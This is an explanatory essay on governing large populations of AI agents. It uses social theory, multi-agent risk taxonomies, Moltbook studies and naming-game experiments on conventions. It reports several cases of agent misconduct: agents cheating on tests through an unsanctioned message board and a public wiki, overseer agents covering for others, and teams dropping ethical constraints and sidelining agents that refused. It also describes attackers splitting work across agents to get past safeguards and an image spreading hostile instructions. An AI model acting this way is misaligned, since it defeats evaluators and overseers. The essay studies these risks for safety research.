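# Governing populations of AI agents: the social and political theories proposed

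## How governing a population of AI agents differs from governing one model

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools, instructions and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps instead of only answering a question. Its tools may include a web browser, a program that runs code, or access to a company's files. In 2026 AI companies ran agents in groups of a thousand or more, and the agents in a group send each other messages, share out work and leave notes for agents that start later. Governing agents means setting rules for what they may do, noticing when they break the rules, and responding. Developers have mostly done this for one model at a time. They train it, test it and release it if it passes. A group can go wrong in ways that no test of a single member reveals, and researchers looking for ways to govern groups have turned to social and political theory, which has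 long dealt with norms, authority, institutions and constitutions among people.

### Agents, copies and populations

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) also defines an agent as a language model with access to tools. It defines an agentic system as a collection of agents that interact with people and with an environment to fulfil given goals. The environment covers everything outside the system, including other agentic systems. Another company's agents therefore count as part of the environment, even when they react to everything the system does.

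The idea of an agent is older than language models. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) traces it to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 defined an agent as a computing system, situated in some environment, that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. A multi-agent system is several such agents interacting, whether cooperating or competing. By 2010, research on multi-agent systems had produced communication standards, auctions for allocating tasks and measures of reputation, and Botti complains that current work overlooks them. The complaint is fair, but unlike earlier agents, language-model agents can start talking to unfamiliar agents in ordinary English, without an agreed protocol, and are very easy to copy.

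An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can stop it. An agent population is any set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. Some populations form against their operator's wishes. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own sealed test environment, that used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat.

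### Three kinds of persistence

Agents and groups of agents can persist in three ways, and an operator who wants to interrupt them needs to know which one applies.

One difference is that the agents have a remembered history. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents built on different companies' models pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. Each agent reads its memory file at the start of a session and decides what to add after 40 actions. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes two resulting faults in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Agents forget things and repeat work, and they remember conclusions, such as that somebody has resolved an issue, but lose the doubts that went with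 them.

A group of agents can also keep running while the model under it changes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents that solved a famous problem on the equations of fluid flow. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and sent 2.7 million messages in that time. When a further trained version of the underlying model became available during the effort, OpenAI moved the agents to it, and they continued the work.

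Finally, shared records can outlast all the agents that wrote them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They worked on one codebase over nearly 2,000 sessions, and it reached 100,000 lines. For a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic kept a common store of theorem statements with plain-language descriptions. The store made up for the agents' fading memory and let them find and reuse each other's results. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the proof with 1,000 agents and a shared database. Such records only help later agents who read them. Kozobarich found that agents in the Village wrote guides for newcomers but then failed to point the newcomers to them.

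An operator can edit a memory file or halt a run, but neither step changes a record that agents share, and later agents may pick up an old mistake from it. Wiping the record removes the good work as well as the mistakes.

### From well-behaved agents to a badly behaved population

Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior fits what the people it should serve intend or value. The case for governing a population of agents as a whole has four premises and rests on the claim that aligned agents do not necessarily make an aligned population.

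1. Developers test agents mostly one at a time, and a pass shows how an agent behaves on the inputs in the test. Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models, as of early 2025, that went beyond individual systems.
2. In a population, an agent's inputs include what other agents send it, and these can change what it does. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests on nine language models, in which a pull towards the majority competed with each agent's own leaning. Conformity could drive whole populations of individually aligned agents into misaligned states, and the states were stable.
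3. Steps that do little harm singly can do a lot together. Hammond and colleagues had the model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles. After each rewrite they checked how many factual questions a reader of the text could still answer. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though no single rewrite aimed to mislead.
4. No agent need see the whole result or have the power to correct it. An agent with one part of a task judges that part.

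A population can therefore do harm even if every member passed its test. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers have to study the group as a whole to find out how often it does.

The most direct test is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same 12 tasks to one model working alone and to a team of agents running that model. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal, in situations based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One asked how a regional bank could raise its profits, a problem that a real lender had solved by discriminating among borrowers. The other two tasks asked a software team for a working program, one to recommend news articles and one to decide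 which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics scores for the proposals were based on the written principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a lone agent scored 2.92 points higher than a group of agents on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because the lone agent refused the task more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found the gap. In the transcripts, agents with a narrow sub-problem dropped the constraints that applied to the whole task, and when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and went on without them, which may explain the gap. Adding a review step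 did not close it.

This is good evidence about teams with a common goal and a division of labour, but weaker evidence for the general claim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys such studies and notes that they use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The group may therefore have only brought out flaws that each agent already had. Ruling this out requires a case in which the agents have no relevant flaw.

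### Three ways to fail and seven things that help

Hammond and colleagues trained one model on what they described as American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each model learned its own rules correctly. On the same road, the two failed to clear a path for the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were simple and are now old, but the result does not depend on weak models, because either rule is safe if everybody follows it, and an agent cannot tell from its own values which rule the other driver has learned.

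Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure among AI agents. Miscoordination occurs among agents that have the same goal. Conflict occurs among agents whose goals differ but overlap. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others, so it includes an exhausted fishery as well as a war. Agents can come into conflict because each is aligned with a different person. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when sellers' agents keep prices up, or when an agent whose job is to oversee another covers for it.

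Seven risk factors make these failures more likely. They overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not offer them as a complete list.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information and can hide or misstate it | An agent overstates its needs, and a deal that suited both sides falls through |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or links alters the whole group | A developer's update cuts off a vast number of agents that relied on the model |
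| Selection pressures | Developers, buyers and regulators decide which agents spread, and may favour bad traits | Customers choose the agent that bargains most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops | In the 2010 "flash crash", US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe, or cannot take back a threat | An automated deterrent retaliates after a false alarm |
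| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Two models that each produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts managed 43% in combination |
| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents opens new routes for an attacker | One doctored image spreads hostile instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

Later events fit the scheme. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes three of the most prominent recent safety incidents as multi-agent in an important way. In one, a hacking group got past a model's safeguards by splitting its campaign among several agents.

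### How far better training would go

A developer may reply that the solution to all this is better agents, since the group would behave better if each agent were more honest, more careful and harder to lead astray.

Improving individual agents would, to a large extent, also improve how a population of them behaves. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) call for far more attention to the shared environment, but they grant that safer agents are likely to make that environment safer. Kozobarich expects longer working memories and better reasoning to remove some of the Village's most basic problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other.

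Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because an agent that serves its operator more skilfully will also be better at finding profitable arrangements at other people's expense. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use the term "agentic alignment drift" for agents that pass every individual audit but converge on collusion when they interact. They conclude that alignment has to be a property of the whole system, including its incentives and enforcement.

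A developer's training also affects only that developer's agents. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on get the catch. Improving the ninety further would not change what the ten do, and if restraint keeps costing money, fewer boats may turn back next time.

A stronger version of the objection is that a developer could train agents to act in groups, with many kinds of partner, and count an agent as aligned only if it behaves well there. That would help, and it may be the most useful thing a developer can do alone. But this version gives up the original claim, because the developer now has to test groups to know whether the training worked, and cannot know in advance which other agents its own will meet. The two drivers would still need someone, or some shared history, to settle which way to move. Better training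 reduces the failures that begin inside an agent, but it is not enough to deal with those that begin between agents.

### A thousand copies

A test of a single agent cannot detect, even in principle, the risk that many agents will fail together. Suppose that 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of occasions. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If they are copies of one model and share a flaw that something triggers in all of them at once on 1% of occasions, that chance is 1%.

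If each of 1,000 agents fails 1% of the time, the expected number of failures on any occasion is ten, whether the agents fail independently or are copies that share a flaw. Independent agents nearly always produce close to ten failures, and produce none only about once in 23,000 occasions. The copies produce no failures 99% of the time and 1,000 failures the rest of the time, so they usually look safer. Testing one agent, however long the test, will show a 1% failure rate in either case. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to run two agents on the same occasions and count how often both fail. Both will fail about once in 10,000 occasions if they are independent, and once in 100 if they share the flaw.

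Real populations lie somewhere between. If N agents each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Even with a modest ρ of 0.1, the share of agents that fail varies as much among 1,000 agents as it would among about ten independent ones.

Copies of a model that share a flaw will fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once, such as a message that passes round the whole group or a market price that they all watch. Having one copy check another does not help if the flaw keeps both from seeing the error. Kozobarich recounts an experiment in which two agents correctly rejected an impostor but mistook their agreement for independent confirmation, when both had relied on the same sign of identity, which might have been compromised.

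It is less certain how alike copies are in practice. When Anthropic set Claude agents to find remedies for flaws in AI models, 98% of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, relied on one published technique. This shows that copies can make very similar choices, but not that they fail together, since the technique may have been a good one.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that operators use a variety of underlying models, watch for correlated behaviour and release updates gradually. But variety can make coordination harder. In their driving experiment, the models that blocked the ambulance were the ones with different training. Copies of a single model are more likely to fail together, so whoever chooses the mix has to weigh that risk against the risk of poor coordination.

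### What a governor of a population has to settle

The developer of a single model does most of the governing. It writes the model's principles, enforces them through training, and revises them in the next version. In a population of agents, no single party does all of these tasks, which may fall to several operators, a platform, a state, or nobody.

Governing a population of agents requires deciding which agents belong to it. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were formally separate but in practice formed a group, and the Navier–Stokes agents changed models halfway through. Someone must also decide which rules apply when agents with different training or different operators meet, as in the case of the ambulance on the road. Rules also need someone to enforce them. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the agents that objected could not stop the others, which left them off the next email. Another question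 is who may change the rules, because a developer that updates a model can alter the conduct of every copy overnight without asking the operators who rely on it. And someone has to answer for an injury that results from a thousand acceptable steps, although no single agent, and perhaps no single operator, did anything that would have failed a test.

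## When a population of AI agents counts as a society

Sociology grew out of the observation that groups of people show regularities that none of their members chose. Auguste Comte, who named the subject in 1839, had earlier thought of it as "social physics". In 1895 Émile Durkheim defined its object of study more exactly as the social fact, a pattern that individuals make together and that each of them then meets as something already there. For example, people don't invent their native language, but they have to follow its grammar to be understood. Similarly, a banknote buys bread because other people accept banknotes, and it keeps its value even if one shopper decides that it is only paper.

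In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, Bülbül (2026) proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among AI agents, can't be explained by any single agent's behaviour, and can shape what other agents do. The definition does not require the agents to be conscious, and Bülbül thinks it is too early to say that AI agents have a society.

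Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a plausible example in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They studied groups of agents that wrote code, made hiring decisions and reviewed scientific papers. They measured how far the agents moved towards the majority, how far they drifted to extremes, and how hard they became to shift as they interacted. In the hiring task, biased agents still influenced the group long after the researchers had removed them, so switching off the biased agents would not have removed the bias.

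### Four properties of a society

A group can have social facts without being a society in any fuller sense. Lee and colleagues require four properties for the fuller sense, though they do not claim the list is complete. They argue that no existing population of agents has all four.

| Property | What it requires | A group that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own interests, or its user's, even against the other agents or the system | A coding team made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer |
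| Rules and governance | Shared constraints settle what agents may do and see, how disputes end and what follows a breach | Agents that meet on the open internet through improvised channels |
| Autonomy | The agents make the decisions, though a user may set the goal | Trading bots that carry out fixed strategies |
| Scale and complexity | A large population interacts over time and produces patterns that its members' behaviour does not explain | Two or three agents haggling over a price |

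Objectives can be individual without being different. Traders who all want to get rich have individual objectives, because each wants the money for itself.

On this view, the coding team is not a society because its members exist only to get the code written, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team. That is right for some purposes, because one operator sets the job and can stop it. But Ganesh and colleagues found that interaction among coding agents hid and amplified the errors they had in common, and the teams that Shen and colleagues tested behaved less ethically than a lone agent, although they too shared a goal. A group whose members have no objectives of their own can therefore still go wrong as a group. Theories of competition and exchange explain little about it, because its members have no separate interests to bargain over.

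Lee and colleagues describe the trading bots as a society of the firms that run them, and attribute any pattern among the bots to human design. People wrote every strategy, but nobody designed the "flash crash" of 2010. Each program had to treat the falling price as a given, even if its own sales were helping to push the price down. This is close to Durkheim's idea, and it doesn't require the programs to be autonomous. Autonomy matters more for responsibility, since a firm can answer for a fixed strategy more easily than for one an agent devised itself.

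The open network raises the harder question of whether a society must already have rules. Lee and colleagues draw on the social contract tradition, in which shared constraints turn a crowd into a society. But if a population needs rules to count as a society, one that is still working out its first rules does not count, and how agents develop rules falls outside the subject.

There is evidence that agents can produce some order without anyone giving them rules. In 2026, agents undergoing a test discovered that they could edit a public wiki and used it to pass each other answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. No one had told the agents how to name themselves or write, and each lasted only about an hour. Yet 94% of the parts of their usernames had already appeared in an earlier name, and agents editing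 the same page tended to use the same terms and number formats.

The wiki had some rules, since its software fixed what an agent could see and a moderator deleted pages. But it had no procedure for settling disputes among the agents, so the population had conventions and almost no governance. The second property doesn't distinguish conventions from governance. It would be better to treat rules as a matter of degree, starting from none. Lee and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that researchers make governance an adjustable variable.

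### Two proposals with no entry requirement

Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI*, are less concerned with which groups qualify than with how to model them. They describe a "multi-agent social system" by the information its agents generate, the influence they have on each other and the network that links them. A modeller should then build in four assumptions from the start:

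- **Strategic heterogeneity:** agents differ in how they act, so a sample of one kind does not stand for all.
- **Network-constrained dependence:** what an agent does depends on the agents it has links to.
- **Co-evolution:** agents change the network while the network changes them.
- **Distributional instability:** the spread of behaviour across the population keeps shifting, even when nothing outside has changed.

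Each one replaces a simplification used in ordinary machine learning, such as the assumption that cases are independent or that future data will resemble current data. Both a coding team and a market can fit this description.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, start from an old dispute in psychology over whether a person's character or situation better explains what they do. Earlier research on learning in groups of machines mostly used agents that began with no knowledge, whereas language models have already learned a great deal about social life in training before they first interact. The interactionist position is that a group's behaviour depends on the interaction between what its agents bring to it and the situations they encounter.

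In their notation, agent *i* observes its environment, *e*ᵢ, receives social information, *d*ᵢ, and forms a new internal state:

*h*ᵢ(t+1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(t+1), *d*ᵢ(t+1))

The social information comes from everybody's previous states:

(*d*₁(t+1), …, *d*ₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(*h*₁(t), …, *h*ₙ(t))

The function *f*ᵢ represents what the agent brings, including its training, and φₜ describes who learns what from whom. Every agent both influences others and is influenced by them, so a change in one can come back to it through the others. A researcher can separate the two influences by putting the same agents in different settings and different agents in the same setting. Ferrarotti and colleagues therefore want researchers to use causal inference more. They also want information theory to track how behaviour spreads, and a "sociology of machines" that is not modelled on human groups.

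The four properties can help someone governing agents judge which theories of society might apply. The interactionist approach can help them decide whom to contact about a fault. They would go to the developer if the fault follows the agents from one setting to another, or to the platform if it stays with the setting.

### What happened on Moltbook

The largest test so far is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities, commenting, voting and earning "karma" from other agents' approval. Most run on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. Within days of its opening, agents had apparently founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and written manifestos on the obsolescence of humanity.

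For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments made by 184,909 active agents between the network's opening and 6 October. Spam bots had flooded fewer than 1% of the posts, but those posts held about half of the comments, so the researchers excluded them. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

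Much of the activity on Moltbook looked familiar when analyzed with measures that other researchers had developed for human networks. A few posts drew huge discussions while most drew little, and the proportional growth in a post's comments fell roughly in line with its age. Upvotes followed a different pattern. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many, because upvotes grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79. Discussions on Moltbook also grew wider without growing deeper, with a median depth of three levels.

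This likeness to human networks may not show much, because Moltbook copied Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by score, and very simple processes can produce the same lopsided distributions. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook lay at or beyond the edge of the human range on several other measures of network structure.

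Ng and colleagues examined whether their four assumptions held on Moltbook. According to a summary of their paper, *Social theory should be a structural prior for agentic AI*, the case study covered about 39,700 agents between 31 January and 8 February. The researchers built a network of replies and sorted agents by number of links into hubs, a middle group and a periphery. Karma changed differently over time in the three groups, and varied more among the hubs. Changes in an agent's karma were associated with its neighbours' earlier karma, and the overall distribution of karma shifted from day to day. All four assumptions therefore appeared to hold.

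Ng and colleagues' assumptions are sensible defaults for a modeller, but this case does not show that interaction among the agents produced the changes. Agents with many links have more chances to earn karma, so a difference between hubs and the periphery need not reflect different strategies. The nine days also included the launch rush and a shutdown of about 44 hours, either of which could have changed the distribution.

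Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for effects on the agents themselves. They define AI socialisation as change in an agent's observable behaviour that sustained interaction in an AI-only society brings about, beyond the agent's own drift and outside causes. They used three groups of measures:

1. For the society as a whole, they counted words and phrases entering and leaving use, and converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average post hardly changed from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from each other and the vocabulary kept turning over.
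2. For individual agents, they checked whether posts changed in response to feedback or to the agents they dealt with. The agents showed strong inertia and hardly adapted.
3. For leadership and shared memory, they looked for agents whose influence lasted and for agreement on who mattered. They found neither, and some of the agents' references to influential figures were hallucinated.

The study concludes that large numbers and dense interaction are not enough to produce socialisation. Most of the evidence for this comes from the second group of measures, because the average of thousands of posts will stay stable whenever the mix of topics does, whether or not the agents affect each other. The study covers at most the first 23 days. It refutes the idea that a large enough population of agents will automatically socialise its members, but it does not show what effect longer memories or shared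 work would have.

This result is consistent with the human-looking statistics, because one study measured how attention spreads over posts and the other measured whether agents change. Conventions also don't require lasting change in any agent. The wiki's agents were gone within hours, so anything one batch passed to the next went through the pages.

### How much people steered

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. The network could not verify that an agent was acting by itself, and a security hole let people post as any agent.

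In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate human from automatic activity by the timing of agents' posts. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The analysis covered the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of those in the data. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

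After the shutdown, every agent needed a person's help to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 36.9% of agents overall. Irregular posting therefore seems to go with an attentive owner, but it does not show who wrote a given post. An agent's timing was also unrelated to how promotional or forced its posts looked.

The findings on famous episodes give more reason to doubt the early excitement. Ning Li traced the origins of six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently run by the same operator, had produced 32% of all comments.

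People also steered agents indirectly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they chose the material, the direction and the limits, and left individual posts to the agent. De Marzo and colleagues, in their Moltbook study, think the volume of posts makes it implausible that people controlled each interaction. It can be true both that people started many of the striking episodes and configured nearly every agent, and that agents wrote much of the text.

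Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Moltbook is large, but its public record gives little evidence that its agents are autonomous or have stable individual objectives. This makes it poorly suited to studying what agents want, though it is still a reasonable place to study what happens when thousands of them read each other's output.

### Are the agents only imitating?

A sceptic can go further and argue that a "society" of agents is a genre of text, with nothing social to study. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including forum arguments, scripture and manifestos, so on a site that looks like Reddit they write what people write on Reddit. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that much of the field borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its principles,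 including those on the social side of agency.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the sceptic in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*. They analysed 361,605 Moltbook posts and 2.8 million comments, and inspected the OpenClaw software that assembles the text an agent receives before it writes. What agents wrote depended mainly on the contents of that text, including their identity files and instructions. Dube and colleagues interpreted the agents' behaviour as a response to that text, rather than as the learning from each other that earlier studies had reported. Nearly half of the comments were greetings, promotion or stock replies.

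Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post written after the network's first weekend, offers a good test for such cases. Suppose an agents' religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath. If its followers keep using tools that day, the religion is only a topic of conversation, but if they stop, it matters to anyone who relies on them, wherever the agents got the idea.

The best reply to the sceptic accepts that agents imitate and looks at what imitation does in a group. On the wiki, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 cases in which two forms competed for the same use, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They modelled the chance that an agent would write form A as

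P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page. The term μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when it can see only B, and μ_B is the reverse. The researchers read these two terms as the agent's own habits. The rest of the formula is copying.

The formula gives a rough measure of how far the sceptic's point holds. For habits such as capitalisation and number formats, μ_A and μ_B together averaged 0.28, so the model's existing tendencies had a considerable influence. For names coined on the wiki, they averaged 0.09. Training gave the agents the disposition to copy, but they could not have learned from it which coinage had become standard on a particular page. When the majority on the page disagreed with the majority in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

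A simulation based on this rule reproduced the pattern in the real wiki, where each page was fairly consistent internally but differed from the others. The rule also implies that the first agents to write strongly influence later ones, even if they put little thought into what they wrote. People also copy each other, and similar models reproduce how first names rise and fall in popularity.

Copying can also make a group perform worse. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents in a network repeatedly guessed where the payoff was highest. The language-model agents copied more often than human participants did, and their guesses soon bunched together. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.25 for the language models, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two simpler search algorithms.

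Sceptics are right about much of Moltbook. Pious or angry posts are not evidence of belief, and similar text can come from training, owners' instructions or contact with other agents. But a shared error or entrenched convention has the same practical effect whether it arose from imitation or from reasoning.

### When a social theory carries over

AI agents can reproduce the outward signs of almost any human institution, so a resemblance is easy to find and does little to prove that a social theory applies to them. It is safer to apply a theory only where the assumptions its explanations depend on hold for agents.

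A theory can apply to a population even if most of its assumptions are false there, as long as the ones its explanation depends on hold. The theory of cultural copying requires individuals who adopt what they see roughly in proportion to how often they see it, whether or not they have childhoods or feelings. The wiki's agents met this requirement, so the theory applies to them, as does its prediction that early and visible contributions will have an outsized effect.

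*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) shows how a theory of human protest can carry over in part to AI agents. Sociologists of protest hold that events become group grievances through a small number of organisers, or "frame entrepreneurs", who present a court ruling, say, as an attack on people like us. Cha and Kim had a language model code 1,706 Moltbook posts for claims about AI agents as a group with shared interests or rights. Strong claims of this kind appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no event. The community as a whole was not turning news into a common identity, since only 26 of 227 authors had made any strong claim and two of them had written 44% of the total.

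The figures are shaky, since a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims it rechecked. Even if they hold, they match the theory's description but don't support its explanation. Human organisers choose a framing to win people over. Cha and Kim acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the busiest authors had any such strategy or an audience to recruit, or whether their owners had given them prompts that produce this sort of text. Someone who wanted fewer such posts would do better to check a handful of configuration files than to negotiate with the agents as if they were a movement.

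A social fact, in Durkheim's sense, exists outside the individual and constrains it, and the conventions on the wiki did both to some degree. But their constraint came largely from the text on the page, whereas a human language constrains its speakers through years of learning and the reactions of everyone they talk to. A site's operator can rewrite that text in an afternoon, and so has a power over the agents' conventions that no government has over a language.

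## Conventions and norms among agents

The wiki's agents came to use the same names and number formats largely by copying what was already on the page, which makes these shared habits conventions. A social norm also requires that those who follow it believe others would think it wrong not to. Some rules hold only because somebody has the power to enforce them. Whether agents can govern themselves depends on which of these three kinds of rule they can produce, since a convention only works where each agent does best by doing what the others do.

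### Two agents and one file

Suppose two coding agents want to edit the same file. If both write at once, one destroys the other's work, and if both hold back, nothing gets done. After some collisions, the agents settle into a pattern in which the later arrival waits. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such conventions in 1969. Each agent waits because it expects the others to do so, each prefers to wait as long as the others do, and a different pattern, such as the earlier arrival giving way, would have worked as well. An agent that breaks the convention alone ruins its own edit, so the others don't need to punish it.

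Now suppose five agents are queuing for the file, and the agent that has it could save itself trouble by breaking the pattern and keeping it until its whole task is done. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it, and expect enough others to think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Releasing files promptly is a norm in this sense if the agents do it because of both expectations and would stop if either failed. Keeping the file is best for an agent without the norm, whatever the rest do, but the norm makes releasing it best as long as the others release theirs and object to anyone who doesn't.

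The operator could instead announce that an agent holding a file for more than ten minutes loses access for the day. An agent can obey this enforced rule without any beliefs about what the other agents do or think. Software that refuses a second edit isn't a rule, because no agent can break it.

An observer has to change something to tell these cases apart, because a log of who waited for whom would look much the same in all of them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes tests that make no assumptions about what goes on inside an agent. The observer checks that behaviour has become more uniform, then removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and sees whether the pattern disappears. The observer also runs the system many times from similar starting points to see whether different groups settle on different patterns. Waiting caused by locked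 files would fail the first of these interventions, because it would continue without rewards and punishments. A race among trading firms to be fastest would fail the repeated runs, because every market ends up at the highest speed the technology allows and the group never had a choice.

These tests suit language models, whose inner workings nobody can yet interpret with confidence, but they distinguish norms from other patterns differently than Bicchieri does. They count a pattern as a norm if an agent that departs from it ends up worse off because of how other agents act, even when none of them objects. By that standard "the later arrival waits" is a norm, since both agents lose their work if they collide.

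### How 24 agents agree on a letter

The best-known evidence that agents form conventions comes from Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which the journal Science Advances published in 2025. They used the naming game, an exercise that researchers had already run with simple programs and with people. It works as follows:

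1. The program picks two agents at random from a population of 24, all running the same model.
2. Each of the two sees ten letters in random order and chooses one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five encounters, with both choices, the result and its score. The program then picks another pair.

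The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a population, and agreement across the group earned no reward. The populations still agreed on one letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, or about 30 encounters per agent, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

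In a version with only two letters, an agent running Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if its first encounter was a match and switched 97.3% of the time if it was not. If one letter becomes slightly more common by chance, agents using it therefore match more often and are more likely to keep it.

### A bias that no single agent shows

The letters did not win equally often, even though all are equally good. Before they had any memory, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By the third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time, and all 40 populations ended on M.

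Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responds to its own history. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The preference was in the model from the start, but it appears only with histories that a population produces. A tester who knew which histories to try could find it in a single agent.

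The researchers then tried to overturn conventions. They started populations in which every agent remembered only agreement on one letter, and added committed agents that always played the other letter.

| Model | Populations that chose the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
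| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

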